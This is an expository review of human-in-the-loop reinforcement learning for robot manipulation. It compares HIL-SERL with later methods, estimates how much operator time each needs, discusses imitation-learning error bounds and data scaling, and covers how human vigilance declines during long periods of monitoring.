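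The imitation policies trained for comparison with HIL-SERL succeeded in 49.7 per cent of trials on average. Ten of them used HG-DAgger, with as many practice attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. The other two, for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, learned by copying 50 and 200 demonstrations, because a person can hardly take over in the middle of such a movement. The paper attributes the whole average to HG-DAgger, but the ten HG-DAgger policies averaged 54.2 per cent, ranging from 2 per cent for the timing belt to 95 per cent for clipping a cable into place. Discounting also made HIL-SERL's policies faster, at 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for the imitation policies.

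A policy that succeeds in all 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. A more serious limitation is that all 100 trials test the same trained policy. Luo and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs, so readers cannot tell how often repeating the training would work as well.

To find out how much the person contributed, they repeated three of the tasks with less human input. The success rates, in per cent, were:

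| Human input | Memory card | Car dashboard | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Full method, 20 demonstrations | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Two hundred demonstrations were enough for the flipping task, where people could barely intervene anyway. They did not help with the dashboard task, in which two arms must lift a dashboard together and press it onto several pins. At ten seconds each, the extra 180 demonstrations would take half an hour of steering the robot, so corrections were probably a better use of an operator's time on the two assembly tasks.

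### The human bill for one task

Luo and colleagues don't publish a total for the operator's time, but it can be estimated from their settings for the memory card. The robot chose ten actions a second and took 32,000 steps, so it was moving for about 53 of the 90 minutes. Resets, pauses and computation filled the rest. Each attempt lasted at most 100 steps, so there were at least 320 attempts.

Before training, the operator spends about five minutes collecting examples for the classifier that detects success, then records 20 demonstrations. *Res-HIL* reports that 100 demonstrations of a similar peg task took about 30 minutes, so 20 should take about 6. During training the intervention rate fell to zero, but the paper shows this only as a curve. If we assume the rate fell in a straight line from 40 per cent, the operator would steer for a fifth of the 53 minutes.

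| Work | Attention | At the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for the classifier | 5 min | 5 min |
| 20 demonstrations | 6 min | 3 min |
| Training | 90 min | 11 min |
| Total | 101 min | 19 min |

This total for human time excludes choosing and mounting cameras, programming the reset movement, collecting extra examples where the classifier makes mistakes, and running the tests. Someone also occasionally had to put the card back in its fixture so that the robot could grip it again.

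A falling intervention rate reduces only the time the operator spends steering (the right-hand column). On these figures, she steers for 8 minutes in the first half of training and less than 3 in the second, but watches for 45 minutes in each. If the rate had started at 80 per cent, she would steer for 21 minutes, twice as long, and still watch for 90.

An operator who rarely touches the controls may still need to stay to prevent damage. With *HiL-ResRL* (2026), a method that trains small adjustments to a fixed policy, the robot had 15 safety incidents when it practised alone and 2 when a person supervised.

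Resets can also take up a person's time. In at least five of the twelve HIL-SERL tasks, someone put the parts back by hand. The timing belt task took 108,000 steps, with at most 200 per attempt, so a person set it up at least 540 times in six hours. In Jenga whipping, an extreme case, the intervention rate was zero throughout, but a person judged each of about 500 attempts and reset the scene after it. The session lasted 75 minutes, and the robot moved for 17 of them.

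An intervention rate alone is therefore a poor measure of an operator's workload. *Mulligan* (2026), which tested HIL-SERL in simulation, reports both the operator's hours and the share of steps under human control, and more papers could do the same.

### The same method in other laboratories

In September 2026, a separate team at Tsinghua University reported much worse results with HIL-SERL (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *ReF-HIL*). The team ran it on five tasks of their own, with 20 demonstrations each and about an hour or less of training. HIL-SERL succeeded in 16.7 per cent of trials at pushing a T-shaped block into place, 6.7 per cent at fitting a gear and 1.7 per cent at unscrewing a bottle cap. It never succeeded at plugging in a power cord or routing a two-branched cable. The team's new method, ReF-HIL, had final success rates of 91.7 to 100 per cent and first reached 90 per cent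 after 18 to 63 minutes. Even HG-DAgger beat HIL-SERL on all five tasks, which reverses the original ranking.

Other teams got better results with it. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 93 per cent for closing a bin, 47 per cent for picking up a spoon, 27 per cent for pushing a T-shaped block and 0 per cent for hanging a decorative knot on a hook. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 58 per cent over five tasks. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports an average of 81 per cent, with a person in control for 34 per cent of the steps.

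The best HIL-SERL results outside the original laboratory come from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the system on six tasks until it reached 100 per cent success on each. They made the tasks easier by starting every attempt from the same arrangement.

| Study | Tasks | Training time | HIL-SERL's success (%) | Average (%) |
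|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 12 | 1 to 6 hours | 100 on all | 100 |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | 6, fixed starts | as long as needed | 100 on all | 100 |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | 5 | 23 to 143 minutes | 10 to 85 | 58 |
| *Res-HIL* | 5 | 20 to 45 minutes | 0 to 100 | 56 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 4 | 40 to 65 minutes | 0 to 93 | 42 |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | 5 | about an hour or less | 0 to 17 | 5 |

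None of these teams rebuilt the original tasks, so their results are not strictly replications. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) comes closest. Its robot had to pick up a USB plug and insert it into a motherboard's port after 20 demonstrations, a task very similar to one of Luo and colleagues'. HIL-SERL reached its peak performance in about 5 hours, compared with 2.5 hours in the original experiment.

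### Why the results differ

Training time must be part of the explanation. The cord that HIL-SERL never managed to plug in at Tsinghua requires much the same skills as the USB plug, so a score of zero after an hour or less is only weak evidence against the method. *Res-HIL* provides some evidence of the same effect within one laboratory. HIL-SERL scored 90, 30, 10, 0 and 0 per cent on the paper's five tasks after ten minutes, and apparently 100, 94, 84, 0 and 0 per cent by the end of training.

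The two zeros need some other explanation, though. In *HiL-ResRL*, HIL-SERL also stopped improving within a 90-minute limit, mainly on tasks that demand exact control of position and orientation at once. In *HiFun* (2026), HIL-SERL still needed frequent help after an hour with a robotic hand, when the paper's own method hardly needed any. *HiFun* also points out that if each correction ends in success, the success rate during training looks excellent however little the robot can do alone.

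The size of the workspace probably matters as much as time. Zhao and colleagues moved objects by up to 30 centimetres along each axis and left the gripper free to rotate, whereas earlier studies moved them by less than 10 centimetres. Tripling each side of the search region multiplies its volume by 27. Luo and colleagues varied the memory card's starting position by 4 centimetres and 6 degrees, and acknowledge that they did not randomise extensively. Zhao and colleagues say HIL-SERL is particularly sensitive to workspace size because its critic learns values from the robot's own experience. The critic learns little about the region near the goal when a person pulls the arm back whenever it strays. The perfect scores with fixed starting positions are consistent with this explanation.

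Tuning is harder to judge. Luo, Wang and colleagues adapted the public code to their robot and gave every method the same demonstrations, pretraining budget and update schedule. That is fair in one sense, but the schedule may suit ReF-HIL better than the other methods.

Zhao and colleagues found that HIL-SERL is more sensitive than most methods to when the operator takes over. An operator who steps in at every small mistake would get worse results from the same code. In the procedure they recommend, the operator performs the whole task in the first three to five attempts. After that, when the robot goes badly wrong, she lets it keep trying until time runs out. If it goes wrong twice in the same place, she steps in early the next time, and after five failures in a row she performs the full task again. Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody can follow this procedure strictly.

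Bad luck is a weak explanation for poor results on all five tasks, at least with the same people at the controls. The margins of error in the ReF-HIL paper come from three batches of 20 trials with the same trained policy, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ. But while an unlucky run might spoil the result on one task, it is unlikely to spoil all five. *Res-HIL* trained each policy three times, and the success rates never differed by more than 4 percentage points.

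Everyone who reran HIL-SERL was proposing a rival to it. People know their own method best and have little reason to keep adjusting a competitor that is losing. Zhao and colleagues' method, SiLRI, also did worse when another team ran it. It hung the knot every time in their laboratory, but scored between 0 and 55 per cent on the five tasks at Tsinghua. The two laboratories did get roughly similar results on the one task they share, pushing the T-shaped block. SiLRI scored 67 per cent in Zhao's laboratory and 55 at Tsinghua, while HIL-SERL scored 27 and 17. ReF-HIL's scores also come from its inventors, and the next team to use it as a baseline may well report lower ones.

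Time and workspace probably account for most of the gap, but they don't explain why HIL-SERL made almost no progress on unscrewing a bottle cap, which ReF-HIL learned in 18 minutes. Anyone using HIL-SERL on a new task should expect it to work if the starting positions vary little, and plan for several hours of an operator's attention instead of one.

### Getting more from each correction

Most of the newer methods try to shorten training by using the operator's actions more directly than HIL-SERL does, without copying the clumsy ones.

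SiLRI copies people only where they are consistent. Suppose β(s) is the average human action in state s, and π(s) is the policy's action. Training reduces

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1)

where the first term favours valuable actions, the second favours copying, and λ(s) sets the balance separately for each state. If the policy strays from β(s) by more than people's own variation in that state would justify, λ(s) grows. Otherwise it shrinks towards zero. People pick up the knot in nearly the same way each time, so the robot copies that part. They fumble differently each time at the hook, and there the robot relies on its own value estimates. In the tasks where Zhao and colleagues plotted it, λ averaged more than 1 early in training, which gives copying over half the weight, and later settled near 0.3, or 23 per cent.

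SiLRI at least halved the time that HIL-SERL needed to reach 90 per cent success, saving 18 minutes. In the knot-hanging task, it reached a steady 100 per cent after an hour, while HG-DAgger fell to 40 per cent as clumsy corrections accumulated. But SiLRI's success fell to 53 per cent when the experimenters moved the knot just before the robot grasped it. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that a person with no skill at the controls learns to hang the knot in a few minutes.

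Liu, Liu and colleagues went after a problem already familiar from the jammed plug: a rescue that ends in success makes the mistake before it look valuable. Their method, PACT, first trains a small network on the demonstrations to estimate how far along the task is. When this estimate drops shortly before a takeover, PACT marks the steps from the drop until progress resumes, or until the takeover if it doesn't. It then compares the critic's values for the two actions available at the moment of takeover:

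gap = max(Q(s, robot's action) − Q(s, person's action), 0)

and subtracts a share of this gap from the learning target of each marked step. The last step loses the full amount and the first only about 5 per cent of it, since earlier steps are less likely to be at fault. If the critic gives a shove 0.7 and the operator's correction 0.5, the last marked step loses 0.2 and the first 0.01. If the critic already prefers the correction, nothing changes.

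This assumes that the person's action is the better one, which Teegavarapu and colleagues found was often not the case. PACT still raised the average success rate from HIL-SERL's 58 per cent to 82.5 per cent. On the marked steps, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the eventual return by 0.02 to 0.11, while PACT's underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15. Oddly, PACT's error was larger in four of the five tasks, so its advantage may come less from accurate estimates than from cautious ones.

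PACT's figures also allow a comparison of steering and watching time with real data. Average training time fell from 81 minutes with HIL-SERL to 63 with PACT, and the average intervention rate fell from 47 to 32 per cent. Multiplying the two for each task gives an average of roughly 40 minutes of steering with HIL-SERL and 24 with PACT. Steering time therefore fell by about 40 per cent, while watching time, which is the full training time, fell by 22 per cent.

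ReF-HIL starts from the observation that a critic learning from rare rewards undervalues the early steps of a long task, because success has not yet spread back to them. It therefore trains a second learner mainly on successful human experience: the demonstrations, and takeovers that the operator carried through to the end. This learner suggests a reference action a_ref in each state and estimates its value, I(s). The main critic splits every action value into two parts:

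Q(s, a) = B(s) + [A(s, a) − A(s, a_ref)]

B(s) is the value of the reference action, and the bracket is how much better or worse action a is. On states from successful human experience, training penalises the critic by

max(0, I(s) − B(s))²

which is zero unless B(s) falls below the human reference. The reference therefore acts as a soft floor, and the robot's own experience can still raise the value above it. In addition, up to ten of the robot's actions before each takeover have to rank below the reference action, which stops a rescue from making the mistake look good.

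In one cable-routing attempt, the critic's estimates after five minutes of training were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.65 without the reference.

The other half of ReF-HIL limits which actions the robot may consider. A network learns a score H(s, a) for how close an action is to what people did in that state, and an action is within the limit if its score is at least 90 per cent of the reference action's. The limit is wider where people's actions varied more. Inside it, the robot simply looks for the most valuable action and pays no penalty for differing from the person. Outside it, the critic's own estimate no longer counts, and the value becomes

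B(s) − c − ‖a − a_ref‖²

where c is the small cost of a step. If the reference action is worth 0.6 and c is 0.01, an action at a distance of 0.5 gets 0.34, even if the critic would have guessed 0.9. A lucky-looking guess about an action nobody has tried can't lead the robot astray, and the last term draws it back towards the reference.

Both parts helped on cable routing, where success fell from 95 per cent to 46.7 per cent without the value reference and to 76.7 per cent without the action limit. With an added penalty for differing from the reference action inside the limit, success after 70 minutes was 45 per cent instead of 90, with one training run of each. On the gear task, however, the robot did better without the action limit, succeeding every time and needing half as many steps. People's corrections on that task may have been too inconsistent to be worth staying close to.

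ReF-HIL needed 18 to 63 minutes, excluding pretraining, and the operator also had to mark the moments when an attempt was beyond recovery. Someone still has to watch the robot, but shorter training reduces that watching time, which a lower intervention rate alone cannot do.

Liu, Yu and colleagues tried to do without the operator's corrections. Their system, AutoSERL, needs one demonstration. When the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from a moving section of the demonstrated path, a planning program steers it back. If the arm gets stuck near the socket or hook, the program withdraws it and replays that part of the demonstration. The program stops intervening once the robot has completed an attempt with fewer than ten interventions. AutoSERL reached 100 per cent success at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks. For a simple insertion from a fixed start, much of the operator's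 contribution may be just keeping the arm near a path that works. AutoSERL's training still needed a person to provide the rewards by labelling the outcomes of the attempts.

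## Can short guidance replace a large dataset?

Luo and colleagues' robots never fitted the car dashboard after 200 demonstrations without corrections, but they succeeded every time after 20 demonstrations and a training session with corrections. One likely reason is that demonstrations seldom show how to recover from a mistake, which is the weakness DAgger addresses. More demonstrations might make up for this, depending on how errors in copying them grow over a task and what else the extra data contain.

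### How copying errors add up

Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of steps, measured in the situations the expert gets into. The task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1 (for example, 1 for a step spent in a jam). Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the clone's extra cost compared with the expert can grow with the square of T. Ross and colleagues state the bound as

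extra cost ≤ εT²

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from how long a mistake can last. With T = 50 (five seconds of movement at ten actions a second) and ε = 0.001, the clone makes at least one mistake in about 5 per cent of attempts. If it never gets back to a situation covered by its training data, half the steps in those attempts go wrong on average. Across all attempts, that is about 1.25 steps per attempt, half the bound of 2.5.

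Now suppose the robot also learns from corrections in the situations it gets into itself, as in DAgger, and that its error rate *there* is ε. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

extra cost ≤ uTε

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u, and only when the two disagree, so it adds at most uε on average. Over T replacements, the total is at most uTε. With u = 1, the bound is 0.05 instead of 2.5 for 50 steps, and 0.2 instead of 40 for a 20-second task of 200 steps.

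These numbers somewhat overstate the advantage of corrections, because ε means something different in the two bounds. A clone that errs once in a thousand steps on clean demonstrations may err far more often when plugs jam, and reducing that rate to 0.001 takes more training. Ross and colleagues' guarantee for DAgger requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT.

The advantage also depends on whether the expert can recover from a mistake. If she can free the plug in a few steps, u is small. If one wrong action drops the plug on the floor, the rest of the attempt can be lost, so u can be as large as T and both bounds give 2.5. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query a perfectly consistent expert while it learns.

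### Are corrections better in general?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) dispute the usual conclusion in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showing that plain cloning often does much better than the quadratic bound suggests. They analyse the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt, instead of counting errors step by step. If training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability, the bound on this chance is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations and does not grow with the length of the task.

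An attempt with a departure can lose at most the whole reward, R. This leads to the guarantee

loss ≤ 8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals T and the loss grows linearly with the length of the task. If the only reward is 1 for a plugged-in plug, length drops out altogether. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000.

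Foster and colleagues also prove that, under the same conditions, no method that consults the expert during training does better in general, which is a serious objection to the standard argument for corrections. The conditions are that the learner uses one policy throughout the task, that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and that the learner's network can represent the expert exactly. Almost all practical systems meet the first. Human operators don't meet the second. When the expert's actions vary, cloning learns more slowly, and halving the loss can take four times as many demonstrations, but consulting the expert still brings no general gain. The third condition may matter more. Foster and colleagues give guarantees for cloning when the network can't represent the expert exactly, but they don't study this case thoroughly, and they acknowledge that their comparison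 with corrections may not account for it.

Robots raise a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A clone never reproduces a movement exactly, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that its errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable. If an error of a tenth of a millimetre grew by 10 per cent per step, it would reach nearly 12 millimetres after 50 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that Foster and colleagues' result is poorly suited to continuous control because it requires a closer match to the expert than a learner can achieve there. However, in Foster and colleagues' experiment with a simulated two-legged walker, which has continuous actions, longer tasks did not increase the loss. A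 clone's errors can therefore grow exponentially but do not always do so, and demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations protect against such growth.

The answer also depends on how one counts human effort. Foster and colleagues count complete demonstrations. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count the states that an expert labels, and prove that interactive methods can beat cloning by that measure. Their measure makes sense for an expert who labels only the few steps around a jam. But an operator who corrects five steps may have watched five hundred, and the measure omits that time. It therefore suits a program that picks out difficult moments and sends them to a person better than it suits someone sitting beside a robot arm.

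### What a large dataset buys

All of these bounds are for a robot that will later do the same task in the same kind of setting. They don't show whether it can pour from an unfamiliar bottle in an unfamiliar kitchen, and people collect large datasets mainly so that robots can handle such changes.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how much data this takes. Researchers in Beijing and Shanghai recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which let them work in many places without moving a robot, and tested the cloned policies in more than 15,000 robot trials. The two main tasks were pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. Testers scored each step of a task, and a perfect performance counted as 1.

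Variety in the training data mattered most. As the researchers trained on more combinations of a place and an object, the shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law. With 32 combinations, the mouse policy scored 0.93 in new places with new objects. The researchers predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 combinations. At that rate, halving the shortfall takes nearly four times as many combinations.

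Adding demonstrations with the same places and objects soon stopped helping. With 16 places and four objects in each, performance levelled off at about 800 demonstrations, although more than 6,400 were available. New places were harder to handle than new objects. Training on eight objects was enough to score above 0.8 with unfamiliar ones. The researchers recommend visiting as many places as possible, using a different object in each, and recording 50 demonstrations per place.

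They then tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, collecting data in 32 places for each. In eight new places, the towel policy succeeded in 87.5 per cent of trials and the charger policy in 90 per cent. Four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon, which is 8 to 10 person-hours per task if an afternoon is four to five hours.

This is less data than "large dataset" suggests, but each policy can do only one task. A robot that follows instructions for many tasks needs far more data. Open X-Embodiment, the largest robot dataset when the scaling study appeared, contains over a million recorded trajectories from 22 types of robot. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the company Physical Intelligence trained their π\*0.6 model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Ten thousand hours is about five years of full-time work for one person.

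π\*0.6 is a vision-language-action model. *PACER* (2026) credits such models, including π0.5 and its successor π0.7, with carrying skills over to new tasks, robots and instructions. It also points out that some industrial jobs, such as taking products apart, offer few demonstrations, and that testing a robot on them is expensive.

A model trained on broad data can still be unreliable. Teegavarapu and colleagues call policies trained on large datasets brittle, and a test with LEGO bricks shows that even a small change can cause failures. In *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 to sort bricks by colour, using 500 recordings (10.7 hours) from the public dataset ABC-130k. Their bricks were smaller than those in the recordings. The robot often approached a brick correctly but did not close its gripper far enough to hold it, and it sorted only 54 per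 cent of the bricks in the time allowed.

### The prior data behind "limited data"

Methods that need few demonstrations often rely on large datasets of other kinds. Luo and colleagues' assembly robots started with a vision network pretrained on a large public image collection. Without this pretraining, a robot would have to learn from its own camera images both what a plug looks like and how to move it.

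In the scaling study, the water-pouring policy used DINOv2, a network pretrained on images, and scored 0.90 after further training on about 1,800 demonstrations. A network of the same design without pretraining scored 0.03 when trained on the same demonstrations. Pretraining alone was not enough, since the policy scored 0.00 when DINOv2 was kept fixed during training. Larger versions of the network did better, with scores of 0.66 for the small version, 0.81 for the medium and 0.90 for the large.

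These figures come from tests in unfamiliar places. A robot that practises and works at one table may manage without pretraining, because it only has to recognise that table. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Its system normally starts from the pretrained model π0.5, but it also reached a perfect score without a pretrained model, although it took longer. This was tested on at most two short tasks, picking up a cube and flipping a toy egg.

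### Adding a short period of practice

Many teams now combine the two approaches. They take a large pretrained model, show it some demonstrations of the new task, and then let it practise, with or without a person to correct it.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, did this for folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. Their method, RECAP, works in rounds. The robot makes several hundred attempts, some by itself and some with an operator who can take over, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A value network then learns to predict how many steps remain before the task is done, with a large penalty for failures. If V is minus the predicted number of remaining steps, the advantage of an action is

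A = V(50 steps later) − V(now) − 50

Suppose the network predicts that 100 steps remain. If it predicts 40 after another 50 steps, the advantage is −40 + 100 − 50 = 10, meaning the robot is 10 steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If it predicts 70, the advantage is −20. RECAP labels each recorded action as good or bad depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold, and the model learns which actions go with which label. When the robot works, RECAP always gives the model the good label, so the model can learn from clumsy attempts without imitating them.

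RECAP labels every human correction as good. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, but the participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study did not always do so. However, Amin and colleagues use corrections to fix large mistakes and leave finer points, such as speed, to practice.

The method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour for espresso and for varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. On an easier task, folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised output by 50 per cent. Amin and colleagues didn't use corrections for this task because the robot was becoming nearly as fast as the experts, which made it hard to correct.

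In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this to practice without corrections, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test. The result is therefore poor evidence that practice alone can fix a recurring mistake.

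The paper doesn't report human hours, but it does report that an operator supervised and corrected 429 attempts at espresso, 287 at varied laundry and 720 at boxes over two rounds. If each attempt lasted as long as the time limit for success, an operator spent about 24 hours on espresso, 40 on laundry and 120 on boxes. The true figures could be higher or lower, and these estimates leave out the initial demonstrations, the labelling and the resets. This is a small amount of work compared with the model's pretraining, but it still takes days of an operator's attention.

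EXPO-FT needed much less time for simpler tasks. Dong and colleagues first fine-tuned π0.5 on 10 to 40 demonstrations per task. During practice, the model generates eight short sequences of movements, and a small second network makes a slightly adjusted copy of each. A critic then estimates the value of each of the 16, and the robot carries out the one with the highest estimate. An operator with a 3D mouse can override any movement, and the model itself continues to train on the results.

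On eight tasks, including pool shots and hanging up string lights, the fine-tuned model succeeded in an average of 20.5 out of 30 trials before practice. After an average of 19 minutes of practice, it succeeded in all 30 on every task. Further training with HG-DAgger instead, which only copies corrections, raised the average to 22.1. Thirty successes out of 30 are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

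The 19 minutes include only the time the robot was moving. Someone also had to record the demonstrations, reset several of the tasks between attempts, and wait while the model updated. Recording would take about 8 minutes per task at the rate reported for *Res-HIL*, so an hour per task seems a reasonable guess for the total.

Corrections mainly saved practice time. When Dong and colleagues halved the number of corrections or left them out, EXPO-FT still reached 30 out of 30 but needed substantially more practice. That might be acceptable to a team that has a robot available but no one free to correct it.

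HIL-SERL, which starts without a pretrained policy, succeeded in an average of only 5.5 of 30 trials across four tasks in the same laboratory. It never picked up the cube within the normal training time, but did so in 27 of 30 trials after more training. The starting positions also varied much more than in Luo and colleagues' experiments. This supports the view that training time and workspace explain much of the variation in HIL-SERL's results elsewhere.

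### Practising only the difficult parts

Su and colleagues removed human corrections altogether. Their system, PARTS, exploits the fact that long tasks often fail at one or two difficult steps. If a robot opens an earbud case with probability 0.8 and inserts each of the two earbuds with probability 0.35, it completes the whole task in only about 10 per cent of attempts (0.8 × 0.35 × 0.35). If it learns only from complete successes, it learns nothing from the other 90 per cent, and most of its practice goes into steps it can already do. Doubling its success rate on each insertion would quadruple its overall success rate.

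PARTS leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and trains a small corrective policy, with its own reward, for each difficult step. A person chooses these steps and specifies where each begins, what counts as success, and which movements the policy may adjust. Coding agents then write programs that switch the corrective policy on and off, check for success and, where possible, reset the scene. For the LEGO task, the policy could change only how far the gripper opened. After 17 minutes of practice, the robot sorted 82 per cent of the bricks.

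On a second task, unplugging a cable and plugging it into another router, the robot's success rate rose from 50 to 95 per cent after 29 minutes of practice. Its success rate at putting earbuds in their case quadrupled, but apparently only from about 10 to 40 per cent, judging by the averages Su and colleagues report.

PARTS still needed a person to write the specifications, review the programs' decisions, free earbuds from the case and check whether they were properly seated. The small amount of practice also built on a lot of prior data. The earbud policy started from 8.5 hours of demonstrations, only 32 minutes of which Su and colleagues recorded themselves.

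Su and colleagues also ran EXPO-FT without corrections. On the cable task it succeeded in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 10 for the model it started from, and sometimes could no longer unplug the cable. Dong and colleagues had found that EXPO-FT can work without corrections, but Su and colleagues used long tasks, rewarded EXPO-FT only at the end, and stopped its practice after the time that PARTS had needed. Corrections may therefore matter more when a robot rarely finishes the task unaided. This comparison is also another case of a team testing a rival's method.

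*BEE* (2026) still uses human corrections and tries to learn more from each one. It trains a network to predict how a person would correct the movement a pretrained model proposes, and how consistent that correction would be in each direction. As with SiLRI, the robot stays close to the human action only where people are consistent. The robot succeeded in 91 per cent of trials on average, compared with 58 and 42 per cent for two other methods that build on pretrained models.

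### Hours per task, and how far the skill travels

The human times below are estimates based on the number and length of the attempts, except for PARTS, where only the robot's practice time is available.

| Approach | Robot data from elsewhere | Time for one task | Where the skill worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL, memory card | None | 1.7 hours of human time | Same workstation, starts varied by 4 cm |
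| 1,600 demonstrations in 32 places | None | 8 to 10 hours of human time | New places and new objects |
| EXPO-FT | π0.5's training data | About 1 hour of human time | Same workstation, varied starts |
| PARTS | π0.5's training data, plus 8 to 11 hours of demonstrations for two of the tasks | 17 to 29 minutes of robot practice where reported | Same workstation |
| RECAP | Tens of thousands of hours | 24 to 120 hours of human time for corrections | Varied laundry, including in a new home; boxes in a factory |

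For a single workstation, corrections clearly take less human time than collecting a varied dataset. That advantage can disappear if the robot has to work in many places. A team that had to repeat HIL-SERL's 1.7 hours of training at every new site would, after five or six sites, have spent as much time as the four data collectors spent on one task. The comparison is rough, since pulling out a charger is easier than inserting a memory card, and the policies trained on varied data succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, not in every trial. Corrections are still the better choice for a factory that needs near-perfect insertion at one station, but a company that sells robots for people's homes can hardly send an operator to each of them.

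An hour of guidance can be enough for users of a pretrained model, but only because other people have already recorded the thousands of hours of data it was trained on. That advantage shrinks for a job unlike anything in those recordings. Duke's description of training through human interactions "instead of datasets" fits small games like those in GUIDE much better than it fits these robots.

According to *OopsieRecover* (2026), existing methods mostly treat a correction as one more example to copy, so it helps in a new situation only if the robot has collected enough corrections in similar ones. The paper proposes a system that uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to infer why the person intervened. For example, if the person moved the robot's arm away from a glass, the useful lesson would be to avoid glasses wherever they are. The robot stores the inferred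 reason as a constraint on its movements and applies it when the same circumstances recur.

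## How long can a person guide or watch an agent well?

The estimate of 1.7 hours of human time for the memory card assumes that the operator's attention is equally good throughout. But she may watch less well in the second hour than in the first, and her job changes as the robot improves.

Suppose a person watches a robot for one hour. If she intervenes 30 per cent of the time, she steers for 18 minutes. If that falls to 1 per cent, she steers for only 36 seconds but still watches for the full hour. If each takeover lasts six seconds, she goes from stepping in every 20 seconds to stepping in every ten minutes.

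The attention of a person guiding or watching an agent can fail in three ways. Constant scoring or correcting can tire her. If she seldom has to act, she may miss the moment when she should. And if she has seen the agent succeed many times, she may stop checking it, even when she is fresh at the start of a shift.

### Mackworth's clock

Research on prolonged watching began in the Second World War, when British airborne radar operators searching for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force and published his results in 1948. Shalev describes the main experiment, the Clock Test, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved round a plain white surface one step a second, and participants had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. The skips made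 up 1 per cent of the steps, but they came six times as often as the robot operator's takeovers at an intervention rate of 1 per cent.

Participants missed more skips after the first half-hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of sessions lasting up to two hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book, puts the initial fall in accuracy at about 10 per cent, followed by a slower decline. Participants who rested for half an hour after the first half-hour recovered fully.

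Psychologists call this fall the *vigilance decrement*. The chapter reports that in many later experiments it was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it began within the first few minutes. GUIDE's trainers, who worked for ten minutes, would have finished before most of the decline. HIL-SERL's operator would have spent more than half of her 90 minutes with the memory card after the decline was complete. The comparison is rough because GUIDE's trainers were scoring all the time and HIL-SERL's operator was busy at first.

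Watching a robot is probably harder in some ways than watching a clock. People detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even if signals make up the same share of events. They also do worse when events come at irregular times, because they can't rest between them. A robot arm that moves continually gives its operator few safe moments to look away.

However, a jammed plug stays jammed, unlike Mackworth's skips, which lasted only an instant. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals persist (reported in Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). An inattentive operator is therefore more likely to notice a jam late than to miss it. She is more likely to miss something brief, such as the gripper pressing too hard for half a second.

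### What gets worse, and why

An operator who misses more errors may have become worse at telling them from normal behaviour, or she may want more evidence before she steps in. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities by using two rates. The hit rate H is the share of errors she catches, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless moments at which she steps in anyway. Then

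d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. *Sensitivity*, d′, measures how well she can tell errors from normal behaviour. The *criterion*, c, rises as she becomes more reluctant to step in.

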